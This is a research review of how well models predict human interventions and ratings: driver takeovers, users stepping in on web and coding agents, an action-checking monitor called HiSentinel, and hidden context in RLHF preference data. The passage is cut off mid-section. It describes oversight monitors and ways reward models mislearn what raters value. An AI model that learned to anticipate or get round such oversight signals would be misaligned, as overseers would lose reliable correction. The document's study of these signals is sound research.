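The predictors received five seconds of data and estimated whether a takeover would follow within three seconds. The test trips came from 20 drivers who were not in the training data, but the same roads could appear in both sets. Testing on new drivers matters because a predictor scored 0.532 on later trips by drivers it had trained on, compared with 0.479 on trips by new drivers. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score the base rate, which is the proportion of samples followed by a takeover.

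| Inputs | Pedals and steering included (base rate 0.120) | Pedals and steering withheld (base rate 0.035) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data only | 0.441 | not reported |
| Vehicle data and driver monitoring (attention and eyes) | 0.479 | 0.056 |
| The same, plus the driver's body pose | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Vehicle data, driver monitoring and video features | 0.460 | 0.049 |

Data about the driver improve the scores in the first column. But a driver usually starts to take over by moving a pedal or the wheel a moment before the assistance switches off, so some of the success comes from detecting a takeover that has already begun.

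To remove this advantage, Wang and colleagues withheld the pedal and steering signals and ended each pre-takeover window at least one second before the driver acted. Performance with driver monitoring fell from 4 times the base rate to 1.6 times. Pose still seemed to help slightly, both on the test set and on a separate validation set, where the score rose from 0.075 to 0.102. But the test set had only 92 takeovers left, and the uncertainty ranges with and without pose overlap on a related score that counts each takeover once.

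Adding the video features lowered the score in both columns. More information cannot make an ideal predictor worse, so this drop reflects the learning method, and the video may still contain something useful.

Wang and colleagues think the low scores reflect missing information rather than weak models. The same methods worked when the pedal signals were present, and neither more elaborate networks nor windows of up to a minute helped. This is reasonable evidence, but recognising that a driver has pressed the brake is much easier than predicting that she is about to. The benchmark also has no camera facing backwards or sideways, so a car that a driver sees in her mirror and reacts to would be a hidden variable for every predictor in the table.

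Even if data about the driver predicted takeovers clearly better than the vehicle's data did, that would not show that the driver had noticed a danger. In a collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, 41% accompanied a turn or a lane change. A glance over the shoulder may predict such a takeover very well, because it shows where the driver wants to go. An agent that treats every takeover as a warning may wrongly learn that the driver's usual motorway exit is dangerous.

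### A gap without new information

That larger collection comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which also reports log loss. Wang and Zhou looked at stretches in which an assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead, and used only the car's own records to predict whether the assistance would disengage in the next quarter of a second. Most disengagements followed a driver's input. The test drivers were not in the training data, but again the training and test roads were not kept separate.

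There were 308 disengagements in 17,013 quarter-second intervals. If the losses use natural logarithms, predicting that base rate every time would give a log loss of about 0.0906. Using the car's current data reduced the loss by about 9%, to 0.0823. Wang and Zhou then added excess looming, which measures how much faster the gap is closing, relative to its size, than a model of human braking would predict. The loss fell to 0.0816.

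The researchers calculated excess looming from the car's own records, so this small improvement is not evidence about what the driver knew beyond them. When they instead added one second of raw motion history, the loss rose to 0.0828, even though more history cannot hurt an ideal predictor. A more flexible model with the raw history did about as well as the one with excess looming. Before attributing a gap to new information, a tester should therefore check whether a better predictor that uses only the vehicle's data closes it.

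Their video review found a more plausible hidden cause. In 97 of 323 safety-critical cases where the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, that vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or did not match them. The driver could therefore react to information that was not available to a predictor using the log. The car itself may still have detected the vehicle, since the logs do not include the internal tracking of factory-fitted systems.

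The log-loss comparison probably excluded many cases of this kind. It included a disengagement only if the log had data on the vehicle ahead for at least 90% of the seconds around it. That requirement makes sense for a study of braking, but it removes situations in which the driver was most likely to have seen more than the log recorded.

### What a gap of zero rules out

A gap of zero rules out only the tested inputs as sources of missing information. Adding a thermometer to the warehouse robot will not improve the predictions, but the robot still won't detect the forklift. Similarly, a driver's heart rate might not help predict takeovers even if she often takes over because of cars she sees in her mirror.

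Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a cause that depends on two of them together. Suppose the aisle has two doors, each independently open half the time, and a supervisor stops the robot whenever exactly one is open. Knowing the state of only one door leaves the chance of a stop at one half, so testing each door separately gives a gap of zero, even though the two doors together predict every stop.

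## Web and coding agents: interventions the screen barely predicts

A driver can notice a car in her mirror that no camera has recorded. Someone supervising a web agent sees less that the agent can't, because they both look at the same page, but she knows what she wants and the agent may not. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can predict interventions in this setting in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*.

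The CowCorpus dataset contains 400 task records from 20 people, who each completed 20 tasks with a browser agent that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before carrying it out, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

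### Predicting interventions step by step

At each step, the predictor received a screenshot, a text outline of the page's structure, the earlier actions and the agent's proposed next action. It had to decide whether the agent should continue or ask the user. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 others, of which 37 (14.7%) were interventions. They kept each task record entirely in either the training set or the test set, but the same people and the same ten shared tasks could appear in both.

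The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. The three commercial models received instructions but no examples or further training.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 0.853 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 0.147 | 0.147 | 1.00 | 0.257 | 37 | 214 |
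| GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.182 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.681 | 0.179 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.681 | 0.213 | 0.432 | 0.286 | 16 | 59 |
| Gemma 27B before fine-tuning | 0.239 | 0.154 | 0.919 | 0.264 | 34 | about 188 |
| Gemma 27B after fine-tuning | 0.853 | 0.500 | 0.216 | 0.302 | 8 | 8 |

The fine-tuned Gemma has the same accuracy as never predicting an intervention, because its 8 false alarms cancel out the 8 interventions it caught. Its F1 is only slightly above the 0.257 from always predicting one, and would have dropped to 0.235 if it had caught two fewer interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, at 0.318, when it was given two examples and allowed to reason first. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might predict better from the same inputs.

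Still, the fine-tuned model did better than chance, since about half of the 16 steps it flagged were interventions, compared with the two or three expected among 16 random steps. If the steps were independent, random picking would find eight or more only about once in 1,000 tries. But with so few cases, the model's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and its true recall from 0.1 to 0.4. If anything, these ranges are too narrow, because steps from the same task resemble each other. The test set is large enough to show that interventions are at least partly predictable, but too small to rank the better models. The training data contained fewer than 200 interventions, so part of the low recall may come from a weak predictor rather than missing information.

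### How accuracy rose by more than 61 points

Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved accuracy over the base models by 61.4–63.4%, by which they mean percentage points. The gains mostly reflect how badly the base models did. The base Gemma model predicted an intervention at almost every step and had an accuracy of 0.239. After fine-tuning, it predicted "continue" nearly every time, and its accuracy rose by 61.4 points to 0.853, the same accuracy as a program that always answers "continue". Its F1 rose only from 0.264 to 0.302.

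Fine-tuning raised LLaVA's accuracy from 0.183 to 0.817. Its original scores imply that it often gave neither of the two permitted answers, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format. The published scores for the fine-tuned version are also inconsistent. Its precision implies 9 false alarms, but its accuracy implies 17. With 17, its F1 would be 0.26 rather than the reported 0.296.

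### Preferences the user has not stated

Some of the reasons participants gave for stepping in, such as the agent repeating a failed action or ignoring a price limit, should also be visible to a predictor that has the history and the instructions. A trial at Meta confirms that such causes matter. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for loops, failed tool calls and departures from instructions in a coding agent's log, and tells the agent how to correct itself. The software ran on half of the live traffic, and engineers in that half intervened significantly less often per session.

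Other reasons for intervening are not in the log. Participants in the web study said they often didn't mention preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent do something they didn't want. The preferred brand is a hidden variable that affects both whether the user intervenes and whether the purchase is useful to her. An agent trained on her intervention might learn that putting toothpaste in a basket is risky, even though the same action with her preferred brand would have been fine.

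A microphone could have supplied the missing fact about the forklift, but a user's preference may not exist yet when the agent needs it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, allows for preferences that are only partly formed, or that users don't know they have until the interaction reveals them. If a user doesn't discover that she dislikes a brand until she sees it in her basket, no earlier record could contain that fact.

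The value of the inputs the predictor did have is less clear. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet was more accurate with both the screenshot and the page outline than with either alone, but its F1 was lower with both (0.160) than with the outline alone (0.208). Removing the user's earlier actions lowered accuracy from 81.36% to 76.27%. Those percentages match 48 and 45 correct answers out of 59, so the apparent benefit of history may be a difference of three steps.

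### Testing for differences between overseers

The researchers sorted their 20 participants into four styles of supervision, based on how often and how late they intervened, how much of the work they did themselves and whether they handed control back. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent, while "collaborative" users stepped in earlier and briefly. "Hands-off" users left the agent alone. Their records had no interventions to predict, so the researchers excluded them from training and testing. This also removed the clearest difference between people, since knowing that a user is hands-off would predict her behaviour almost perfectly.

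To measure such person effects, a tester can run the added-inputs test with the overseer's identity as the extra input. She should also train a predictor on identity alone. If the combined predictor outperforms that one too, the situation matters as well as the person. The test sessions must be new but should come from people in the training data, because an unfamiliar name has no predictive value. For new users, a few of their earlier decisions can replace the name.

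The identity-only predictor is needed because a predictor can get a high pooled score without using any information about the situation. Suppose two overseers watch equal numbers of steps, and one intervenes at a random 20% of them and the other at a random 2%. A predictor given only the overseer's identity will score a random step with an intervention above a random step without one 73% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%. Within either overseer's steps, the same predictor can do no better than guessing.

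Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found this pattern in programs that read a coding agent's work so far and predict when it will fail. These programs reached an AUROC of 0.62–0.63, while a score based only on how often other models had failed the same task reached 0.92. Among runs on the same task, predicting from the model's identity gave 0.72, and predicting from its work gave 0.60–0.61. Adding the programs' output to task difficulty and model identity made no measurable difference. The same comparison would work for interventions, with overseers in place of models. CowCorpus suits it fairly well because everyone did the same ten tasks, although the runs diverge once someone intervenes.

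Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, ran something close to a person-effects test. Survey participants decided whether an imagined assistant could share various kinds of personal data. A model given a participant's age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, but none of her past decisions, predicted her choices with 66.9% accuracy, slightly worse than the 69% achieved by always predicting "allow". Adding her decisions on one to four earlier queries raised accuracy to 77.7%, and adding all available ones raised it to 85.1%. The study counted only answers that participants had marked as "always" or "never", which probably made people look more consistent than they would be in everyday use.

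Guo and colleagues tested for group differences by fine-tuning LLaVA separately on each of the three remaining styles. For each group, the model trained on that group best predicted when users would intervene, except that the hands-on model did better than the takeover model on takeover users. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of data, since the takeover group had only 11 interventions in 131 steps, compared with 37 in 296 for the hands-on group. If they set aside the same share for testing as in the main experiment, the test set had only about two takeover interventions, which is too few to tell which model is better.

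Even the successful group models may have learned little more than how often each group intervenes. Grouping people by style is also partly circular, because the researchers derived the styles from the interventions themselves. A fairer test would assign each person a style based on some tasks and predict their interventions on others.

Stable differences between people and hidden facts about the situation need different remedies. If one user is more cautious than another, adding her identity to the inputs solves the problem. Identity would not have helped with the forklift, because the same supervisor stops the robot on one run and not on the next. A favourite brand has elements of both, since it may stay the same for years but matters only when the agent is shopping. Even then, knowing who the user is won't help predict the brand unless she has bought toothpaste before.

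Differences between overseers and facts that only the overseer knows can both mislead an agent that can't observe them. Suppose one overseer intervenes 20% of the time and another 2%, regardless of the page, and a company assigns the first to payment pages and the second to search pages. An agent trained on their interventions will learn that payment pages are ten times as dangerous as search pages. If the overseers swapped places, it would learn the opposite. Adding the overseer's identity to the training data would not help, because each overseer supervises only one kind of page. The company would need to have each of them supervise both kinds.

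### Labels that use evidence from after the decision

Information about the overseer can also come from after the moment being predicted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its work in 45.7%. A language model read summaries of whole sessions and sorted them by type of user, such as "expert nitpickers", who keep correcting the agent towards a fixed goal, and "mind changers", who switch goals partway through. These labels are useful for describing sessions, but a predictor told at the start of a session that the user was a mind changer would be getting information about what she did later.

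In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately used later evidence to make training labels. Their system, HiSentinel, is a small language model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, send the agent back with a suggestion, or pause for human input. Some of the training data come from SWE-chat, but GPT-5.5 assigned most of the labels, rather than taking them from interventions people made. It read the task, the history, the proposed action and what happened next, and was instructed to judge whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to complete the task.

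Human reviewers then rejected 570 (25.3%) of the 2,252 proposed interventions. They mainly checked steps that GPT-5.5 had marked for intervention, so they would have caught far fewer cases where GPT-5.5 wrongly allowed an action.

A label of this kind depends on the observation and history, X, and on later evidence, E, but the predictor receives only X. Suppose 100 runs reach the same point with the same history and the same proposed edit. In 30 of them, the edit later causes trouble and the labeller marks an intervention. The best possible prediction is then a 30% chance of intervention every time. Its average log loss is 0.88 bits per label, and more training data can't reduce that.

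Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general version for a student model that learns to match a teacher given extra information, in their case the solution to a maths problem. The student does best by matching the teacher's average over everything the student cannot see. The remaining loss equals the information that the unseen material carries about the teacher's answer.

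Hindsight labels still have some use, since 30% is a sensible estimate of the risk. But failing to predict them does not suggest that an overseer had private information, because nobody knew at the time how the run would turn out. The labels are also guesses about what an intervention would have achieved because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, each record contains only what happened under the choice actually made.

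HiSentinel reached an F1 of 0.790 for interventions on 1,243 test decisions. About a quarter of the decisions in the dataset are interventions, so always predicting one would give an F1 of roughly 0.4. The margin over this baseline is much larger than in the web study, but the prediction tasks are quite different. HiSentinel had to reproduce the judgments of one labeller applying written criteria at points the researchers had selected, whereas the web models had to predict the choices of many people with their own preferences.

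During training, HiSentinel also learned to match a larger teacher model that could see the outcome. F1 fell to 0.751 with a teacher that couldn't see it and to 0.733 with no teacher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight, because all three versions trained on the same labels, which already drew on later evidence.

Hindsight might also help more in some places than others. Hossain and colleagues got better results by training mainly on solutions that reached the right answer, where the teacher's extra information made little difference. Zhao and colleagues used their teacher only where knowledge of the outcome raised its confidence in the correct label, and dropping this restriction lowered F1 to 0.774. The restriction also filters out the teacher's mistakes, which may be why it helps.

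HiSentinel did much worse on an outside collection of failed coding runs, where it had to find the earliest decisive error. It picked the exact step in 9.8% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the same small model with step-by-step prompting and no special training.

The more informative test is to let HiSentinel intervene and count how many tasks the agent completes. On 50 programming tasks, an agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder solved 15 alone and 22 with HiSentinel, gaining eight it had failed alone and losing one it had solved. In an evaluation that did not consider how the runs ended, 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions were rated beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful.

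The agent solved 18 tasks when HiSentinel had learned from a teacher that couldn't see the outcome, and 22 when the teacher could. That difference could easily be due to chance. The total also fell from 22 to 18 when the researchers reused stored calculations to save computing time, a change that altered only 13 of 896 decisions in a matched check.

They also tested HiSentinel on 100 tasks with essential details removed, which a simulated user could supply if asked. The agent solved 23 alone and 33 with HiSentinel. The other methods could question the same simulated user but rarely did.

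## Chatbot ratings: how much variation the recorded data leave unexplained

The web study recorded too few interventions to show how much of the variation came from things not on the screen. Ratings of chatbot answers are easier to collect in bulk. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a reward model that scores new answers. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

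Chatbot ratings, like interventions, can depend on something the model never receives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users rate information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The hidden context is the user's income. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so the reward model learns to score this information low, and the students who need it hear less about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count, which ignores how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another.

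### Splitting the variance

The variance of I has two parts, where p(X) is again the probability of an intervention given the observation:

Var(I) = Var(p(X)) + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))].

The first is the variation that the observations predict, and the second is the unexplained variation. The explained share is

r² = Var(p(X)) / Var(I).

It is 0 if the observations are useless for predicting interventions and 1 if they settle every decision.

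In the warehouse, Var(I) is 0.108 × 0.892 = 0.0963. Without the lamp or a microphone, p(X) is constant and r² is 0. With the microphone, p(X) is 0.9 on a tenth of the runs and 0.02 on the others. Its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.88² = 0.0697, so r² rises to 0.72. (The earlier figure of 65% was in bits, a scale that weights errors differently.)

The same split of the variance works for scores in place of yes-or-no decisions. With chatbot ratings, however, the record contains only choices between answers, not scores, so both parts of the variance have to be inferred from those choices.

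### A mean and a spread for each answer

Distributional preference learning does this by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In the mean-and-variance version, a network gives answer a a mean score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). If a rater preferred a to b, the training loss is calculated as follows:

1. Treat the two scores as independent draws from normal distributions.
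2. Their difference then has mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)².
3. The probability that a scores higher is Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).
4. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the means differ by 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model gives the answer with the higher mean a 92% chance of winning. The loss is 0.08 if the rater prefers that answer and 2.54 if she doesn't. With standard deviations of 2, the chance drops to 64% and the losses are 0.45 and 1.02. A wide spread therefore raises the loss a little when raters agree and reduces it a lot when they contradict each other, so the network learns to widen the spread for divisive answers.

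The categorical version gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, instead of assuming a normal distribution. It then adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which a scores higher than b, counting ties as half.

For either version, the explained share is

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]),

where the variance and the average are taken over all answers.

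Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on an artificial problem in which the options are numbers a spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the true score is simply a. From 0.8 upwards, it depends on a hidden coin toss, and is 2a for heads and 0 for tails. The mean score is therefore a for every option, and the variance of the means is 1/12, or 0.083. The variance due to the coin is zero below 0.8 and a² above it, which averages (1 − 0.8³)/3 = 0.163 over all options. This gives

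r² = 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.163) = 0.34.

The coin matters for only one option in five but accounts for two-thirds of the variance. If r² were calculated separately, it would be 1 for the options below 0.8 and about 0.004 for the rest. A tester can find where the hidden variable matters by looking at the spread of each option. In the experiment, the trained models gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8.

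### Real ratings under two instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real conversations from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one part of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other. If a developer pools the two parts without recording which instruction applied, the instruction becomes a hidden variable.

The instruction each rater had followed was not really hidden at first, because the models could infer it from the prompt, much as the robot could infer from the lamp that a forklift was coming. Most prompts in the helpfulness part of the data were ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore picked half of the data at random and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel it under the opposite instruction. As a result, some of the ratings in the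 test come from a model rather than from people.

| Ratings used for training | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, instruction not recorded | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the mixed ratings, as expected. But r² is 0.53 for mixed instructions in one version and for a single instruction in the other, so the value is hard to interpret without a comparison from the same version. The researchers had that comparison because they had created the hidden variable themselves, but a developer with one pooled dataset would not have it.

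Training details also affect r². The categorical version received a small bonus for spreading its probability over several scores, which lowers r². The models for a single instruction trained on their data twice and the models for mixed ratings only once, to keep the number of training steps similar. Extra passes can make a network more confident, so the second pass may have widened the gap.

Another problem is that raters only compare answers to the same prompt. If r² covers answers to many prompts, as the definition implies, it depends partly on differences between prompts that the ratings can't determine. Suppose two prompts each have one answer with a mean of 0 and one with a mean of 1, and every answer has a variance of 0.25. The variance of the four means is also 0.25, so r² is 0.5. Adding 2 to both means for the second prompt doesn't change the probability of any comparison, so the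 new means fit the ratings exactly as well, but the variance of the means rises to 1.25 and r² to 0.83. Calculating r² within each prompt would avoid this.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses two simpler ambiguities. The comparisons stay the same if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies all the means and standard deviations by the same factor. Neither change affects r². The paper proposes labelling each answer separately according to whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. These labels would also settle the differences between prompts. For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In the paper's experiments, the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges,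 so the standard deviations may not match how much people disagree.

### Random inconsistency also lowers r²

A low r² may reflect random inconsistency in the ratings rather than something the raters knew that the model didn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues count such inconsistency as hidden context, even when a rater makes a fresh random error about each answer. Their data probably contained a lot of it. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human raters, it agreed with them on 63% of comparisons, while chance would give about 50%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes give ratings without having any underlying preference.

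More ratings of the same kind would not help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose half of the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If the first half choose answer a over answer b with probability q, the second half do so with probability 1 − q. The average is then 50% for every pair, so the record is the same as if every rater had tossed a coin.

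Asking each rater to choose among three answers removes the ambiguity if scores are a weighted sum of known features and the answers vary enough. For example, when one answer is short, one medium and one long, raters with strong and opposite tastes in length rarely choose the medium one, but raters who choose at random pick it a third of the time.

Asking the same rater twice can also help show why ratings differ. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a comparison on which the ratings split evenly. The raters may be choosing at random, they may belong to two camps with firm views, or they may have no preference and be guessing because the form requires an answer. In each case, two different raters disagree half the time. A rater who answers twice contradicts herself half the time if she is choosing at random or guessing, but never if she has a firm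 view. A "no preference" button then separates raters who are guessing from those who are choosing at random. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and assumed that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first, although real raters may remember what they said.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several raters judged each comparison. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of comparisons in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, the researchers traced over 75% to factors such as the length or complexity of the answers, or a prompt that allowed more than one reading. This suggests that much of the disagreement is not random. But finding a plausible cause for a disagreement doesn't show that each rater would choose the same answer again.

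Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the mean-and-variance loss identified the comparisons that divided raters most. It barely beat guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other. This may be because it assumes that the two scores are independent, whereas a rater who judges one answer generously may judge a similar answer generously too. In the extreme case, a hidden mood that raises both scores equally never changes which answer she prefers, so comparisons can't reveal it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the scores to be correlated and also used how strongly raters preferred an answer, the AUROC rose to 0.62 on the first dataset but only to 0.58 on the second.

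Information about the raters can help separate noise from stable differences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, this recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater and the interaction between them, and recommends repeated measurements when people genuinely differ in how they judge.

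A separate spread for each answer also doesn't show which people hold which views. Suppose one group likes A and B and dislikes C, while a second group of the same size has the opposite tastes. All three options have the same mean and spread. But delivering A and then B pleases the first group twice and the second never, while delivering B and then C pleases each group once. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by learning a set of complete reward functions, aiming to include one for each group. Its main theorem assumes noise-free ratings, so it doesn't help distinguish a small group from a careless rater.

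### Two overseers watching the same scene

An overseer may react to a fact hidden from the agent as well as to her own tastes. A second overseer watching the same scene can help separate such facts from noise.

Let S be the full scene, including what the agent can't observe, and let g(S) be the probability that an overseer intervenes. Two overseers watch the scene without communicating and make decisions I₁ and I₂. Assume g is the same for both and their lapses are unrelated.

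1. In a given scene S, the decisions are independent, so both overseers intervene with probability g(S)².
2. Many different scenes can produce the same observation X. Averaged over these, both intervene with probability E[g(S)² | X].
3. Each of them alone intervenes with probability p(X) = E[g(S) | X].
4. The covariance of the decisions is the probability that both intervene minus the product of the separate probabilities: Cov(I₁, I₂ | X) = E[g(S)² | X] − p(X)² = Var(g(S) | X).

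The covariance is therefore exactly the variation that comes from parts of the scene the agent can't observe. The variance of the interventions now has three parts:

Var(I) = Var(p(X)) + E[Var(g(S) | X)] + E[g(S)(1 − g(S))].

They are what the observations predict, what the overseers share beyond the observations, and noise.

In the warehouse, two supervisors who can hear forklifts both stop the robot with probability 0.81 if a forklift is coming and 0.0004 if not, which works out to 8.14% of all runs. If their stops were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.108² = 1.17% of runs. The difference, 0.0697, is the covariance between their stops. It is 72% of the variance, leaving 28% as noise. For two supervisors who stop the robot at random, the covariance is zero. In 1,000 runs, the supervisors who hear forklifts would both stop the robot about 81 times, compared with about 12 times for those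 who stop it at random, so the contrast would show up quickly.

This test gives the same 72% as adding the microphone, but the tester does not need to guess what the supervisors are reacting to. She does need to record both supervisors' decisions. If the first button press halts the robot, the second supervisor may never get to decide. A simulator would solve this, as would a short delay before the halt where that is safe.

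The test also depends on a good predictor. Real camera images rarely repeat exactly, so the tester has to replace p(X) with a trained predictor q(X) and average the product (I₁ − q(X))(I₂ − q(X)). If she trained the predictor on other runs, the expected result is the covariance plus the predictor's mean squared error, E[(p(X) − q(X))²]. The error from a weak predictor can therefore be mistaken for evidence of hidden information. If the lamp is in view but the predictor doesn't use it, the test still gives 72%, even though the agent's input contains all the information needed.

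### Showing other people only the recording

The tester can catch this mistake by showing other people the agent's recording up to just before the decision and asking whether they would intervene. If their answers match the actual interventions better than the predictor's do, the predictor missed information in the recording. If the supervisors on site agree with each other but the viewers can't predict their interventions, the recording probably lacks what the supervisors reacted to. The viewers may need practice with feedback first, because someone who has never worked in the building has no reason to look at the lamp.

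Chatbot ratings come close to this second check, because raters normally see the same text as the reward model. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, agreement between raters was low, at 0.27 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences between the raters, or noise, are a more likely explanation than hidden facts about the conversation, since nobody had more than the text. The tunnel study also showed many people the same recordings, but had no on-site overseers to compare those people with.

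Researchers could easily extend the experiment with two instructions to a test with two overseers. For each comparison, they would draw one instruction at random, give it to two raters, and leave it out of the record. If the raters shared no other influence, the covariance of their choices given the text would measure the effect of the instruction. If the researchers instead drew an instruction separately for each rater, the covariance should be zero.

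### Shared habits and shared mistakes

The covariance includes everything the overseers share beyond the agent's observations, whether or not it is useful information. Suppose the two supervisors always miss the same quiet forklifts, and the same rattling shutter causes all their needless stops. Their decisions then match on every run, so the shared part rises to 100% of the variance, although the presence of a forklift still explains only 72%.

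The shared cause may have nothing to do with danger. Two supervisors might both stop the robot whenever a bell rings in another part of the building, which happens on 10.8% of runs regardless of forklifts. The shared part is again 100%, yet the collision risk estimated from the log is correct, as it was for the supervisor who stopped the robot at random. A high covariance shows that the overseers have a common hidden cause, but only tests that use outcomes can show whether that cause distorts the learner's estimates.

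Working conditions are a realistic source of such causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that paid raters often work in managed production systems and argues that conditions there could shift their labels systematically. Two raters near the end of the same long shift might both start choosing whichever answer is quicker to read. Pairing raters from different shifts or sites would reduce this overlap, as would training them separately.

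Habits tied to something in the agent's input raise r² and contribute nothing to the covariance. If all raters favour long answers out of habit, for example, the model can predict this from the text, but it wrongly learns that longer answers are better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default, because any proposed set of rewards fits the data perfectly under some pattern of default choices.

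The covariance can also be too low. If the second supervisor stops the robot for only half of the forklifts, the covariance falls from 0.0697 to 0.0380, or 39% of the first supervisor's variance. If he wears headphones and hears no forklifts, it falls to zero, although the first supervisor still reacts to every forklift she hears. The same happens when an overseer acts on a private plan or an unstated preference, like the favourite toothpaste in the web study, because a second person doesn't share it. Detecting a private reason would require showing the same overseer the same scene twice, ideally far enough apart that she has forgotten her first decision.

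## Emergency physicians: whether unexplained decisions carry information

Agreement between overseers cannot show whether their unexplained decisions have anything to do with danger, so a tester also needs data on outcomes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, which checks whether people's decisions are still related to outcomes after controlling for the recorded data. The paper applies the test to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding.

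Here X is the recorded data, I is the decision (1 if the physician admits the patient) and Y is the outcome. The physician may also know something that is not in X, such as a remark the patient made. The hypothesis is that I and Y are conditionally independent given X.

The test assumes that every outcome is observable and that the decision does not change it. Neither assumption holds when a supervisor stops a robot. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to decisions that are meant to change the outcome.

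### Swapping decisions between matched patients

Suppose two patients have identical records and the physician admits only one of them. If she knows nothing relevant beyond the records, it is a matter of chance whether she admits the one who turns out to need it. The test compares her results with that kind of chance:

1. Choose L pairs of cases whose records are as similar as possible, using each case at most once.
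2. Count the errors in the real decisions, meaning patients admitted unnecessarily or wrongly sent home.
3. For each pair, toss a coin and swap the two decisions if it lands heads. Leave the records and outcomes as they are.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say K = 1,000.
6. Calculate τ, the share of repetitions with fewer errors than the real decisions, breaking ties at random.

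τ serves as the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true. A small τ therefore means that chance rarely does as well as the physician. The test does not require a model of how physicians decide.

Most pairs are uninformative, because swapping the two decisions changes the number of errors only if the patients differ in both decision and outcome. In those pairs, the physician was either right about both patients or wrong about both.

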